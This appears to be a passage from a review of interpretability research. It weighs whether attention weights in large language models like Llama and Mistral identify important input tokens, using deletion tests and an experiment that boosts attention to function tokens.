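Huang and Chan ran the input deletion test on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with 2,000 texts each from IMDb and SST-2, and questions from BoolQ. They ranked the input tokens by each importance method, deleted 5% at a time and recorded how often the model's answer flipped. A better ranking gives a larger area under the resulting curve. For attention, they used the raw weights in the last layer only.

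Value Zeroing, one of the methods in the table, sets each token's value vectors to zero in turn and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, multiplies attention weights by gradients and adds up the results from several layers. Its figures in the table are for the version that uses the original softmax weights.

| Model and dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Value Zeroing | Grad-ELLM | Random |
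|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDb | 0.257 | 0.168 | 0.193 | 0.262 | 0.252 | 0.177 |
| Llama, SST-2 | 0.331 | 0.274 | 0.306 | 0.346 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.249 | 0.262 | 0.229 |
| Mistral, IMDb | 0.272 | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.227 | 0.189 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 0.355 | 0.283 | 0.284 | 0.349 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.278 | 0.306 | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.234 |

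Averaged over the datasets, attention came first on Mistral and third on Llama, behind Value Zeroing and this version of Grad-ELLM. It came fourth on both models in the insertion test, which adds words back in order of importance and measures how soon the original answer returns, though on Mistral it was within 0.003 of the best method. On Llama, attention took 0.31 seconds per IMDb review, compared with 45 seconds for Value Zeroing.

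Because deletion can produce out-of-distribution inputs, Huang and Chan rely mainly on their other test, which sets embeddings to zero and keeps the same amount of text for every method. In that test, attention on Llama averaged 0.768 for finding words whose removal changes the output, slightly below the 0.779 average for random scores.

That average is misleading, though, because BoolQ dominates it. Scores on BoolQ range from about 1.56 to 2.40, while those on the other four datasets are all below 1. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.567 and the random baseline 0.502, and only Value Zeroing does better than attention, by 0.001. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, attention had the best average for finding words that are enough for the prediction, and the second best for finding words whose removal changes it.

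Huang and Chan then repeated the test with the attention patterns frozen from the intact text, so that the model could not shift attention to other words when some were erased. Several gradient methods did better than attention, though mostly by small margins. On Llama, for example, attention scored 0.569 at finding sufficient words and input × gradient scored 0.582. Huang and Chan take this as evidence that some heavily attended words have little effect on the output, as we would expect if their value vectors are short.

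### Why attention ranks higher than it did in LSTMs

In Chrysostomou and Aletras's deletion tests on LSTMs, attention was the worst of three rankings, and the product of attention and gradient was the best. Grad-ELLM with the original softmax weights uses nearly the same product, summed over layers with negative values set to zero. On average, it did slightly better than attention on Llama (0.284 against 0.276) but clearly worse on Mistral (0.270 against 0.302). The product's advantage over attention in LSTMs therefore doesn't hold reliably in these models, even though Huang and Chan chose the number of layers that worked best for each model and dataset.

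Attention came first partly because the rankings it was compared with were weaker. On IMDb, the plain gradient was no better than random deletion in Llama and only 0.001 better in Mistral. These gradients were also taken with respect to the input words and pass through 32 layers, whereas Serrano and Smith's were taken with respect to attention weights just below a linear classifier. Attention can therefore come first in such a comparison without being a better ranking than it was in an LSTM.

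The results also depend on the task. Attention did well on sentiment but worse than the gradients on BoolQ. Basu and Chakraborty also found that attention did better than the gradient on SST-2, whether they deleted the other words or replaced them. Vashishth and colleagues' argument would suggest the reverse, since BoolQ pairs a question with a passage. But in Vashishth and colleagues' models, one text reached the classifier only through attention weights, whereas in Llama both texts pass through every layer.

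The poor result on BoolQ may also come from using only the last layer. By then, the model may have moved the relevant facts from the passage to other positions, so the last layer's attention would no longer fall on the words that supplied them. Rollout or learned coefficients for each head might recover those words, but Huang and Chan didn't test either, so their results cover only one way of extracting attention from these models.

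Attention sinks probably distort these tests less than one would expect from the size of their weights. A single sink takes up only one place in a ranking, however much attention it gets, and the order of the other words can still be informative. A sink is more misleading when researchers interpret the size of the weights, as people do when reading a heatmap.

### Raising attention to function tokens

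If attention to certain tokens helps a model use its context, increasing that attention should improve the model. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, using articles, prepositions and punctuation. They suspected that these tokens relay information across a sentence. They added a constant of up to 2 to the tokens' attention scores before the softmax, in every head and layer of four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters.

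At the strongest setting, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. These percentages are relative increases in a small weight, not shares of total attention. The increases are also small for a constant of 2, which by itself multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without it.

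The predicted improvement mostly did not appear. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no significant benefit at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse at longer distances, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya call these effects behavioral, but their formula for "degradation" measures how average attention falls with distance, so it isn't clear how far the percentages describe the models' predictions.

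Dangal and Shakya got a different result when they changed the text. Replacing the prepositions before a word in OPT's input lowered the word's probability more than replacing the same number of content words, at 16 of the 21 distances they tested. They conclude that function tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not because of how much attention they receive. This resembles the LSTM experiments, in which changing attention weights often had little effect on the output even though the words themselves mattered.

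But a lack of improvement is weaker evidence than a lack of any change. Training may already have set the attention close to its best level, in which case adding more would not help even if the existing amount were essential. The constant also raised attention in every head, including those that do not use function tokens. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90.

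They also tested whether models whose attention fades faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya say this contradicts the idea that fading attention limits retrieval. However, they measured less fading at that distance in OPT (82%) than in LLaMA-1B (90%), so the model whose attention faded less did better, as would be expected if fading attention does limit retrieval.

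The results within each model fit their conclusion better. OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% at a distance of 10 tokens to 84.0% at 80, while its average attention to tokens that far away fell. But the spacing between the facts also grew with the distance, which may have made them easier to tell apart.
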